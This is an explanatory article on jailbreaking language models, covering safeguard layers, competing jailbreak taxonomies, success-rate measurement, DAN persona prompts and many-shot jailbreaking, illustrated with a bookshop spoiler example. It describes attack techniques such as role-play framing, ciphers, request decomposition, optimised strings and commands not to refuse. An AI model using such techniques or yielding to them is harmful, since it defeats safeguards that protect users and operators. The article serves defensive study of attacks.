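# Jailbreaks on language models: how role-play, encoding and indirection work, and what they reveal about the whole system

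## What is a jailbreak, and what does it have to get past?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards and obtains something they are meant to block. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and then answers requests in ordinary language. The best known are the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model's safeguards are everything its developer, or the business that runs it, has put in place to prevent misuse, including the model's training, filters, monitoring and rules about who may use it.

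The word "jailbreak" is older than language models. In computer security, jailbreaking means removing limits that a vendor has built into a device or its software. The word may come from the "jail" of UNIX-like operating systems, a closed-off part of the file system that hides the rest from a program or user. iPhone owners gave it its modern sense when they altered their phones to run software from outside Apple's channels, and owners of games consoles did much the same. Those jailbreaks change the device, but someone who jailbreaks a language model usually only types text, which leaves the model unchanged.

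Published definitions of a jailbreak differ in how much they cover. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user tries to circumvent restrictions on the model's outputs. It treats the target as a defence inside the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting that bypass a model's safeguards, and its list of safeguards includes separate filters, access controls and later monitoring. According to *Explained*, Kumari's newspaper guide to the subject, Microsoft's security researchers use a still broader definition, which covers any technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail. The two broader definitions leave open which part of the system failed.

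### Training, refusals and the system prompt

Developers build a language model in stages, and the order of the stages explains why jailbreaks are possible. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the stages with the pipeline that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. In the first stage, pre-training, the network processes a large amount of internet text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model can continue almost any text. It has learned a good deal about chemistry, software and the plots of novels, and nothing in this stage teaches it to withhold any of that.

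The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller and better set of examples, in which people have written the replies an ideal assistant would give. Next, people compare alternative replies, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply they would prefer. In the last stage, the language model generates replies, and reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters so that it produces more of the kind the reward model scores highly. Safety training uses the same methods to produce refusals. If the example replies decline to help make a poison, and people prefer a refusal to a recipe, the model becomes likely to refuse similar requests.

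Safety training changes what a model tends to write, but it does not reliably delete what the model learned in pre-training. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can target the safety training stages to recover the underlying capabilities. Developers have tried to remove the knowledge itself by stripping dangerous material from the training data, though this may leave the model worse at generalising and at recognising harmful content. They can also try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject, but researchers have extracted knowledge that was supposedly gone. In most cases, then, a model that refuses a request still has the knowledge to answer it, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to provide that knowledge instead of refusing.

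The system prompt adds another layer of instruction when the model is in use. It contains standing instructions from the operator, the business that runs the service, and the software usually places it before the user's text. The operator might use it to tell the model that it is a financial assistant and should be concise. Developers can train a model to give these instructions more weight than a user's, but the model still receives both as text in a single stream. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of applications built on language models to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

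### The bookshop assistant

Suppose an online bookshop runs an assistant that recommends books, answers questions about stock and discusses plots, but must not reveal how novels end. The shop has put this rule in the system prompt, fine-tuned the model on sample conversations in which the assistant declines to give endings away, and added filters for the same purpose.

A customer directly asks an assistant who took the diamond in *The Moonstone*, Wilkie Collins's 1868 detective novel. The model could almost certainly answer, since summaries of the book are all over the internet. But the assistant refuses, saying that it does not give away endings, and offers to describe the opening instead.

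If the customer put the request another way and the assistant then named the thief, that would be a jailbreak. If the assistant dropped its refusal but named the wrong character, the attempt would have failed, because the customer would have got past the safeguards without obtaining what they protect. It also wouldn't count if the assistant recited its system prompt without naming the thief. People often call that a jailbreak too, but Vassilev and colleagues call it prompt extraction. Anthropic says that it doesn't try to prevent prompt extraction and that it publishes its own system prompts.

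Danger is an important factor that the example leaves out. Anyone can find the thief's name in a library, so the customer gains nothing that was hard to get. Real safeguards concentrate on material such as working attack software, where a jailbreak's seriousness depends largely on what it adds to the tools already available.

### One request through a deployed service

The service applies its account and access rules before the question about the diamond reaches the model. It has the customer's account and perhaps a verified identity, a record of earlier violations and a count of messages sent, but it does not yet consider what she is asking. Operators can refuse an account, limit the number of queries or withhold technical settings that make some attacks easier. These rules depend on reliable records. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models,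 Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The message then goes to an input filter, or classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks whether a request looks harmful. It runs before there is a reply, so it can use only the customer's message and possibly the earlier conversation. A filter that blocks only clearly forbidden requests will miss borderline cases, so Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity filters to also block many requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive. For example, the bookshop's filter might block every message that mentions a last chapter, including one from a customer whose copy is missing pages.

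If the filter lets the message through, the model receives it together with the system prompt and the conversation so far. It does not receive the customer's account history unless the operator's software adds some. The model's training and the system prompt both make a refusal more likely, but anything the customer has written around her question may make it less likely.

An output filter checks what the model has written, so it can catch the thief's name in a reply even when the customer has made the question look innocent. It can still miss the name if the reply disguises it. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that filters built from language models can themselves be attacked, and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

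Many services also give the model tools, and a language model that acts through tools is called an agent. The bookshop's assistant might search the stock database or send an email. The model writes a function's name and input values, ordinary software runs the function, and the result is added to the model's text, usually before the customer gets a final reply. The software that runs the tool receives the requested action, such as an email to a particular address or a database query, but usually little of the conversation that led to it. Protection at this stage comes from permissions. If the assistant has no access to other customers' orders, no wording will make it disclose them. Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model will produce malicious output once malicious people can reach it, and to limit what that output can do.

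Monitoring comes last, sometimes days later. Unlike the earlier layers, it lets the operator look across many conversations and accounts. The operator may notice that one customer has asked about the same diamond forty times in slightly different words, and can then close the account or repair the weakness. This can prevent further answers but can't take back those already given. Monitoring also requires keeping records. For Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that customer data be retained for 30 days, a change it says has real downsides for its customer relationships.

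Security engineers use the term defence in depth for this arrangement of several imperfect safeguards, all of which an attacker has to get past. Anthropic explains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it chose this approach because it suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the government had just acted against its product over a reported jailbreak. But Vassilev and colleagues, who had no such product to defend, had concluded a year earlier that current models remained highly vulnerable and that designers should plan for this.

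### Attacks and failures that are not jailbreaks

People most often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, a term that the programmer Simon Willison popularised in 2022 and whose misuse he complained about in Willison (2024). His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the two by what the attacker exploits. Prompt injection needs an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, whereas jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety measures built into the model itself. The two can overlap in the bookshop example, where a single message from a customer may well get the assistant to ignore its system prompt, which is an injection on Willison's wording, and also overcome its trained refusals, which is a jailbreak. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues has a similar overlap because it allows for "direct"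 prompt injection by the user.

An easier way to tell a jailbreak from a prompt injection is to ask who wrote the hostile text. In a jailbreak, the user writes it to defeat the safeguards. In what Vassilev and colleagues call indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them as though they came from its user or operator. For example, a prankster could hide an instruction to reveal the thief inside a reader's review of *The Moonstone*, so that a customer who asks for a summary of the reviews has the ending spoiled. The user is often the victim in such cases, as she is here. The two can also combine, since the planted text may use a jailbreak technique.

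Retraining a model can also get it to give the same answer. Vassilev and colleagues use the term fine-tuning circumvention for further training that removes a model's refusals or other internal safeguards. This requires control over the model's parameters, either through a fine-tuning service that the developer offers or because the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and run it without the developer's safeguards. If the bookshop's assistant uses an open-weight model, a rival could download that model and train it to discuss endings freely. The shop's filters and account rules would not apply to the retrained model, and its monitoring would record nothing.

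Sometimes the safeguards were never on. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. If a partner used Mythos 5 to write an exploit, we would learn something about the model's abilities and Anthropic's choice of partners, but not that anyone can get the same result from Fable 5. Similarly, the bookshop might keep an unrestricted version for the staff who write its catalogue, and if an ending leaked from that version, it would be a failure of access control.

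Kumari points out that a successful jailbreak does not in itself mean that anyone has hacked the company or stolen its data. Whether that happens depends on what the model can access.

### How much a jailbreak unlocks, and how often it works

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, as when the customer finds a wording that gets her the thief in *The Moonstone* but fails with every other book. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks most requests in a class of harm, which in the bookshop would mean the ending of nearly any novel in stock. Anthropic adds a third category, the minor jailbreak, which gets a blocked request through but reaches only the safety margin, as if the customer with the missing pages had found a way to ask about her last chapter. Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish universal attacks, which work across many requests,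 from transferable ones, which work on models other than the one they were found on.

The distinction mattered in practice in June 2026. Anthropic said the evidence behind the government's order was a potential narrow jailbreak, essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that finding a narrow jailbreak should not be enough reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users.

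How often an attack works is usually measured by its attack success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of tries. A "try" can mean a single attempt or a whole harmful request, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose a tester takes 20 novels, tries 10 wordings on each and obtains an ending 10 times. The rate per attempt is 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. The rate per novel is 5 per cent if all ten successes concern the same book, and 50 per cent if they concern ten different ones. Kumari reports that Anthropic's filters cut the success rate per prompt from 86 to 4.4 per cent in tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. Roughly 440 prompts still got through, but we can't tell from the percentage how many different harmful questions were answered.

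Repetition also matters, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 5 per cent per attempt, twenty attempts give the customer about a 64 per cent chance of learning who took the diamond. Real attempts are not independent, however. A wording that has failed nineteen times may never work, and a customer who learns from each refusal may have a much higher chance of success than the formula gives.

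## How are jailbreak techniques classified?

Most of the ways the bookshop customer can reword her question about *The Moonstone* fall into three informal groups. With role-play, she gives the assistant a character or a story in which it would be natural to name the thief. With encoding, she writes the question in something other than ordinary English, such as a cipher or a language that the assistant's safety training hardly covered. With indirection, she avoids asking the forbidden question outright, for example by splitting it into parts, disguising it as another task or approaching it over several messages.

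Researchers have also published more exact classifications, or taxonomies, but they disagree on whether to sort attacks by what the prompt contains, the weakness it exploits in the model, the access the attacker needs, or how the attacker produced the prompt. This makes results hard to compare, because two studies that report a success rate for "role-play" may have counted different attacks.

### Sorting by what the prompt contains

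The simplest way to classify jailbreaks is by how people write them. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (2025), a taxonomy for practitioners, does this regardless of what happens inside the model. This method is easy to apply, but prompts that look different may work for the same reason.

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, try to group attacks by the main mechanism that gets them past the safeguards, though a reader can usually recognise the mechanism from the text. They have seven families:

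- Impersonation and fictional scenarios: the user sets up a role, a story or a harmless-looking purpose such as research.
- Privilege escalation: the user claims to be an administrator, or tells the model that it is in an unrestricted mode.
- Persuasion: the user argues, flatters, threatens, claims urgency or keeps repeating the request.
- Cognitive overload and attention misalignment: the user adds distracting tasks, makes the prompt very long or breaks the request into fragments.
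- Encoding and obfuscation: the user misspells words, rephrases them, or uses ciphers, other scripts or less common languages.
- Goal conflict: the user adds instructions that compete with the safety rules, such as an instruction not to refuse.
- Data poisoning: the user fills the conversation with false premises or examples of compliance, or builds up to the request gradually.

The last name is confusing, because data poisoning more often means tampering with a model's training data. Here the attacker only affects the conversation.

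*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreak techniques into four families. Perturbation changes the surface of the text but keeps its meaning, for example through typos or paraphrase. Encoding Abuse changes how the text represents the request, or wraps it in a structured format. Overt Carriers use plain language openly, as in role-play or a command to ignore the rules. Composition & Ordering assembles the request from pieces or exploits their order. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, wanted this taxonomy before it built its next jailbreak test. It said existing tests relied on informal collections of attacks, so organisations could not easily reproduce each other's results or justify their coverage to an auditor.

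These families divide into eight categories and 17 narrower types, called leaves. Every prompt must go in exactly one leaf, so that two people who label the same collection get the same counts. The taxonomy covers only attacks that fit in a single message. It excludes indirect prompt injection and attacks that build up over several turns.

### Sorting by weakness, access or production

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, argue that sorting by how a prompt is built reveals little about the model. They start instead from how little of the pre-training text safety training covers, and from the overlap between the replies that people have marked as helpful and those they have marked as harmful. The researchers derive three weaknesses from this:

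- Mismatched generalisation: the model learned about something in pre-training, but safety training never covered that kind of request.
- Competing objectives: a reply would be both helpful and harmful, and the model puts helpfulness first.
- Lack of adversarial robustness: safety training did cover the kind of request, but with too few examples, so small changes to the wording can defeat it.

A fourth category, mixed attacks, covers those that exploit at least two of these weaknesses. The scheme could help a developer decide what to repair, but it is harder to apply than one based on the prompt, because the prompt doesn't directly show which weakness it exploits. Peláez-González and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still don't understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks. The categories are therefore partly hypotheses about causes.

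*SoK* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) starts by classifying attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model. The title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", security researchers' term for a structured survey. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A grey-box attacker also sees some extra information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, usually because the model is open-weight.

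Hong and colleagues distinguish five methods of black-box attack: modifying the prompt, searching automatically for a better one, using other language models to write it, spreading the attack over several turns, and exploiting known weaknesses in the model or its defences. White-box attacks either change the model itself or use its parameters to search for a prompt. Changing the model includes the retraining that Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention, so Hong and colleagues' taxonomy covers more than prompting techniques. They also break attacks down into "atomic" techniques that may overlap, and classify the model's vulnerabilities in a separate taxonomy.

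Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a separate survey with the same abbreviated title, use seven types and place each attack according to its dominant mechanism:

- Logprob attacks use token probabilities or other internal signals to guide a search.
- Shuffle attacks reorder or slightly alter the text.
- LLM attacks use another language model to write and refine the prompt.
- Multi-round attacks work through a conversation.
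- Flaw attacks exploit a specific weakness, such as poor handling of some languages.
- Strategy attacks rely on manipulation that people have designed, such as a persona or persuasion.
- Template attacks start from complete prompts and generate variations.

Of the 34 attacks that Xu and colleagues list, 23 are logprob, LLM or strategy attacks. These are counts of published methods, so they show where researchers have concentrated and may not show what attackers most often do. The types are also defined by different criteria, so they can overlap. "LLM" means that a model wrote the prompt and "multi-round" means that the attack took several messages, and one attack can be both.

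### How the categories line up

The table matches the five detailed schemes to role-play, encoding and indirection. Some matches are approximate, particularly for the scheme by Peláez-González and colleagues, because its categories describe weaknesses that several kinds of prompt can exploit.

| Scheme | Role-play | Encoding | Indirection | Outside all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Encoding and obfuscation | Parts of cognitive overload, goal conflict and data poisoning | Privilege escalation, persuasion, commands not to refuse, automatic attacks |
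| Peláez-González and colleagues | Mostly competing objectives | Mostly mismatched generalisation | No single category | Adversarial robustness, for optimised strings |
| Hong and colleagues | Intent concealment | Obfuscation and encoding | Decomposition, multi-turn techniques | Optimisation, changes to the model or its output settings |
| Xu and colleagues | Strategy | Flaw, some shuffle | Multi-round, some strategy | Logprob |
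| Maple and colleagues (MLCommons) | Overt Carriers | Encoding Abuse, some Perturbation | Composition & Ordering | Override commands, optimisation-based assembly |

The taxonomies classify even a simple paraphrase differently. If the customer calls the thief "the person who came away with the stone", Giarrusso and colleagues would put the change under encoding and obfuscation, while MLCommons would call it a perturbation. Hong and colleagues have a separate class for substitutions and synonyms.

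### Optimised strings

Optimised strings are the clearest example of a technique outside the three groups. They are short sequences of tokens, found by a computer search, that make a refusal less likely when added to a request. The search changes the string a little at a time, measures whether the model is more likely to comply, and keeps the changes that help. With white-box access, an attacker can also calculate gradients, which estimate how much each possible change would help, so the search does not have to test them all.

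The resulting string often looks like nonsense. It gives the model no role to play, and the request beside it may be in plain English, with nothing to decode or piece together. Giarrusso and colleagues note that such strings often transfer between models, so attackers can find one on a model they have downloaded and then use it on another. Hong and colleagues describe other searches that need only the target model's replies, including genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter the most successful prompts.

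Nonsense is statistically unusual text, so a filter can look for it. Researchers have responded with searches that produce fluent prompts, which may look like something a person wrote. The label "optimised" therefore describes how someone produced an attack, and readers can infer little from it about the attack's content. Giarrusso and colleagues accordingly treat automatic attacks as a separate dimension, outside their seven families. The separation isn't complete, though, because their encoding family includes short trigger phrases that a search may have discovered.

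### One attack under five schemes

Suppose the customer sends the bookshop's assistant one message that combines role-play, encoding and indirection. She asks it to play a retired detective, writes the diamond's name in a simple cipher, and has the detective name, one by one, the house guests he cleared, without asking who was guilty.

Giarrusso and colleagues would give this message three labels: impersonation, encoding and obfuscation, and cognitive overload, which includes requests broken into fragments. Peláez-González and colleagues would probably call it a mixed attack, since the detective role exploits competing objectives and the cipher exploits mismatched generalisation. Hong and colleagues would classify it as a black-box attack that modifies the prompt by combining intent concealment, encoding and decomposition.

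The other two schemes allow only one label. Xu and colleagues would probably choose strategy, because that category includes both well-known persona prompts and a method of splitting requests. But a labeller who thought the cipher mattered most could reasonably choose flaw. MLCommons' rule raises the same problem, because the detective belongs to Overt Carriers, the cipher to Encoding Abuse and the piecemeal question to Composition & Ordering. A tester could find the decisive element by removing each in turn and checking whether the assistant still reveals the thief. However, Maple and colleagues want prompts to be classified only by what is visible in them, so the labeller has to judge which element dominates without that evidence.

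Small changes to the attack change its classification again. If the customer had another language model write the message, Xu and colleagues would call it an LLM attack and Hong and colleagues would add their LLM-assisted class, even though the words might be identical. If she spread the attack over five messages, Xu and colleagues would call it a multi-round attack, and MLCommons' taxonomy would not cover it.

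### Test coverage

A taxonomy can show what a test has missed. If a red team tries 200 prompts on the bookshop's assistant and 190 of them involve a character or a story, it has learned little about how the assistant handles ciphers. Maple and colleagues warn that testers tend to neglect less visible styles in favor of famous ones, which can make a system look safer than it is.

MLCommons graded earlier taxonomies against six requirements for building a benchmark, including placing each prompt in a single leaf category, dividing each category by a consistent rule, and covering the major families. The taxonomy by Peláez-González and colleagues met one requirement, the one by Hong and colleagues met two, and the one from Giarrusso's group, which the MLCommons paper cites under Sorokoletova's name, met three. MLCommons' own taxonomy met all six, as expected, since its designers wrote the requirements.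 The grades indicate how well each taxonomy suits a benchmark, so one that scores poorly could still better explain why jailbreaks work.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) later used the MLCommons taxonomy to test eight open-weight models. It gave them 264 harmful prompts, first unchanged and then with jailbreak techniques applied, and the share of responses that broke its safety standard rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. Sorting the results by category showed differences that an overall average would have hidden. The categories with the highest average success rates were "role-play and templates" and "wrappers and schemas", which put a request inside a structured format.

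The taxonomy also makes the gaps in the benchmark easy to see. The team implemented 12 attacks, at least one from each of the eight categories. Each attack belongs to one leaf, so at least five of the 17 leaves went untested. The team also dropped one Content Framing & Deception attack from the results because the automated evaluator could not handle it properly.

### Combined techniques and automatic detection

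Attackers often combine techniques, as Giarrusso and colleagues found when they ran a red-teaming challenge to develop their taxonomy. Forty-eight master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. The nine tasks included getting the model to produce biased or harmful text, reveal parts of its system prompt, and disclose a hidden word.

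The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and succeeded in 185, or 13.6 per cent. The researchers labelled each conversation with every technique it contained. Their counts for the seven families, automatic attacks and conversations without any technique total 2,457, an average of 1.8 labels per conversation. Role-play was the most common technique in combined attacks, with 331 occurrences.

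Excluding automatic attacks, success rates per conversation ranged from 9.4 per cent for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2 per cent for data poisoning, compared with 6.4 per cent when students simply asked. Automatic attacks succeeded most often, at 23.5 per cent, but that was only 12 of 51 conversations, all using strings from earlier research. These figures don't isolate the effect of each family. If a student combined a persona with a cipher and succeeded, the conversation counted as a success for both, even if the cipher contributed nothing. The students also attacked one small model for only two hours, so the results don't show which techniques work best against a much larger model with filters around it.

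Some combinations succeeded more often than these averages. "Do Anything Now", a well-known family of prompts that combines fiction with conflicting goals, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations. Another pairing, which supplied words for the model to say and mixed legitimate aims with harmful ones, succeeded in 6 of 20. The samples are small, but they suggest that testing each technique on its own could underestimate what an attacker can do.

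Giarrusso and colleagues then tested whether their taxonomy would help a model detect jailbreaks. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 model the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded, and asked it whether the user was attempting one. GPT-5 recognised 60 of the attempts (65.9 per cent) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0 per cent) with it. The taxonomy helped GPT-5 catch 13 attempts it had missed before, but GPT-5 also missed 2 it had previously caught.

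This is encouraging but limited evidence for a practical filter. All 91 conversations were jailbreaks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent. We don't know whether the taxonomy made GPT-5 more suspicious of harmless users. The researchers had also refined the taxonomy using patterns they noticed while collecting these conversations, so it may fit them better than it would fit other jailbreaks.

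GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. With the taxonomy, its average recall (the share of labelled techniques it identified) rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for the seven families and from 0.14 to 0.20 for their subcategories.

Developers could instead train a detector on labelled examples, but Giarrusso and colleagues considered their dataset too small for that. Hong and colleagues released a much larger one, JailbreakDB, with 445,752 jailbreak examples and 1,094,122 harmless prompts. It includes tactic labels, and the harmless prompts would let researchers count false positives as well as missed attacks.

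## Why do role-play and fiction weaken a model's refusals?

When a user puts a forbidden question inside a story, a language model's training to follow instructions and continue a text plausibly conflicts with its training to refuse certain requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt named this conflict "competing objectives" in *Jailbroken* (2023), and researchers still use the term. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes it as a contest between being helpful and being safe, in which the attacker gives the model strong reasons to help.

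Suppose the customer asks the bookshop's assistant to write a scene in which a retired detective tells his friends how he solved the theft of the Moonstone. Writing a scene is harmless, and the assistant has had plenty of training to do what users ask. A detective who won't say who did it makes a poor scene, so the most plausible continuation names the thief. But the shop's rule against giving away endings favours a refusal.

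The same rule applied when she asked directly, but the model could follow it and still produce plausible text, because "I don't give away endings" is a natural reply to a direct question. To refuse now, it has to abandon a task it has accepted or break off a story. A claimed purpose, such as research or teaching, can create the same conflict without any fiction, and some attackers have posed as security testers.

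### How training creates the conflict

The conflict is visible in the quantity that developers optimise. In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, reinforcement learning adjusts the model to increase, in simplified form:

reward − β × drift + γ × prediction

The reward is the reward model's score for a reply. Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved since the start of the stage, and prediction measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. The developer chooses β and γ, the weights on these last two terms. A preference for refusals enters mainly through the reward, which also favours helpful replies. The other two terms keep the model close to what it learned earlier, including how stories usually go.

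Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model or more data will not remove this conflict, because the trade-off is part of what training optimises. They suggest that developers might have to incorporate human values from pre-training onwards. Their other explanation for jailbreaks, mismatched generalisation, concerns requests that safety training never covered.

They tested their account in 2023 on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming work. GPT-4 answered 1 of the 32 requests when simply asked, and 7 under an attack that told it to open its reply with a phrase of cheerful agreement. When the researchers replaced that phrase with a plain greeting, it answered 2. A second attack forbade the usual wording of refusals, and GPT-4 answered 8 requests. It answered none when those rules were reversed. So the particular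 instruction mattered, as the theory predicts, and merely adding text was not enough.

The researchers also tried four persona prompts from a website where people shared jailbreaks. Three of them got GPT-4 to answer between 16 and 24 of the 32 requests. The fourth, which also gave the model a villainous character to play, got no answers. But when the researchers moved that prompt from the user's message to the system prompt, GPT-4 answered 17 requests. A character is evidently not enough by itself, and its effect can depend heavily on whether the text carries the operator's authority. An ordinary customer can't write in the bookshop's system prompt, so this attack would need a mistake by the shop as well as a weakness in the model.

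Claude v1.3 resisted these prompts much better. Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack on it failed, although their table shows one succeeding on about 3 of the 32 requests. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. But it also refused a harmless question when the researchers put it inside the same persona prompts, which suggests it had learned to recognise the format more than the harm. Other methods still worked on Claude v1.3, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks in the comparison succeeded.

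These experiments support the theory only indirectly, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic had not released the models or their training data, so the researchers could change the prompts but not the training. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate.

### "Do Anything Now"

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users started to share what became the best-known persona prompts. These told it to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character supposedly free of OpenAI's rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how these prompts spread and how well they worked. They collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or in public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreak prompts, mostly from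 users' tags. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts, 632 posted only once, but 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording and found 131 families. The original DAN family first appeared on 8 January 2023 and consisted of little more than the character and repeated statements that it had no rules. Later families added claims of special privileges, orders to answer every question, or a whole fictional world. Jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, but longer ones were not reliably more successful.

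To measure how often the jailbreak prompts worked, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, and checked their relevance by hand. They combined each question with five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and repeated every combination five times, which gave 107,250 tests per model. GPT-3.5 answered 41.0 per cent of the questions when asked directly, 68.5 per cent on average with a jailbreak prompt, and 99.8 per cent with the most effective prompt.

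The averages hide large differences between subjects. GPT-3.5 already answered 96.7 per cent of the questions about political lobbying, and jailbreak prompts lowered that to 89.6 per cent, partly because writing campaign emails didn't suit some of the characters. On illegal activity, where the model usually refused, the rate rose from 5.3 to 51.7 per cent. The second comparison is more informative about jailbreaks because the model rarely refused the lobbying questions to begin with. The study also tested each prompt as a whole, so we can't separate the effect of the character from that of the orders and claims around it.

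The average success rate for the main families of prompts later fell to 10.3 per cent on the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November 2023, though the model answered direct questions about as often as before. It also refused to do simple arithmetic when the sum came inside one of the old prompts. Shen and colleagues therefore suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts. Small changes in wording could still defeat it, as altering 10 per cent of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7 to 85.7 per cent.

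Role-play jailbreaks are harder to recognise by their strategy than by their wording, because ordinary users also like role-play. When Shen and colleagues compared the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were similar to harmless requests for games and stories. A bookshop chatbot that blocked every request to play a character would also refuse a parent who wants Sherlock Holmes to recommend a book for a ten-year-old.

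### Many-shot prompting

A user can also give a model a character through examples. In many-shot prompting, the prompt contains a long invented conversation in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse, followed by the user's real question. In the bookshop, the customer would submit hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant gives away the endings of other novels, then ask how *The Moonstone* ends. The model can infer from the examples what kind of assistant it is supposed to be, so she does not need to describe the character.

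The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's normally useful ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Given a few English words with their French translations, for example, a model can translate the next word. The attack uses hundreds of examples, which only became practical as developers lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models a little over a year later.

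*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on models from several companies. On Claude 2.0, it failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. The examples could be about different subjects from the final question if they covered a wide range, but examples from a single unrelated subject failed.

The effect grew as a power law, a relationship in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If *P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after *n* examples, the researchers found that, on average:

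−log *P* = *Cn*<sup>−α</sup> + *K*

The left side is zero when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. *C* sets the starting level, the exponent α sets how quickly the examples take effect, and *K* is a floor that more examples cannot lower. When *K* is zero, the relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, with a downward slope of α.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the only forbidden answer is the thief's name, and that *C* = 8, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0. Every fourfold increase in examples then halves the left side. It is 8 after one example, 2 after 16 and 0.5 after 256, so the chance that the assistant gives the name rises from about 0.03 per cent to about 14 per cent and then about 61 per cent. The first few examples seem to have no effect, even though each one makes compliance more likely, so a tester who stopped at five could easily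 conclude that the assistant was safe.

The formula also shows that a lasting defence has to change α. Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised *C* but left α much the same, even when they trained the model specifically to resist short versions of the attack. In the invented case, doubling *C* to 16 means the customer needs four times as many examples to reach the same result. This helps if the context window is too short to hold them, but otherwise it only delays the attack.

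Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, and larger models often learned faster. This suggests that the jailbreak works by the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, so developers might struggle to remove one without damaging the other. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) offers a theory of how the examples combine. In this theory, the model starts with odds that favour safe behaviour, each harmful example shifts those odds towards compliance, and harmless examples shift them back. Examples that resemble each other add less, which would explain why Anil and colleagues needed examples on a variety of topics.

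Later results on training are more encouraging. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on about 4,000 conversations. Some were ordinary, and others were many-shot attacks that ended with the assistant returning to proper behaviour. The training substantially reduced the effect of adding more examples to an attack, and sometimes eliminated it. Even the longest attacks that would fit, usually 48 examples, almost never succeeded. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

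One possible reason for the different result is that Ackerman and Panickssery trained on much longer attacks, with up to 65 examples compared with at most ten in the earlier training. But their model could process only 8,192 tokens. They estimate that on one set of questions the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples, which would need a context window about four times as long. Many current models have far longer windows than that.

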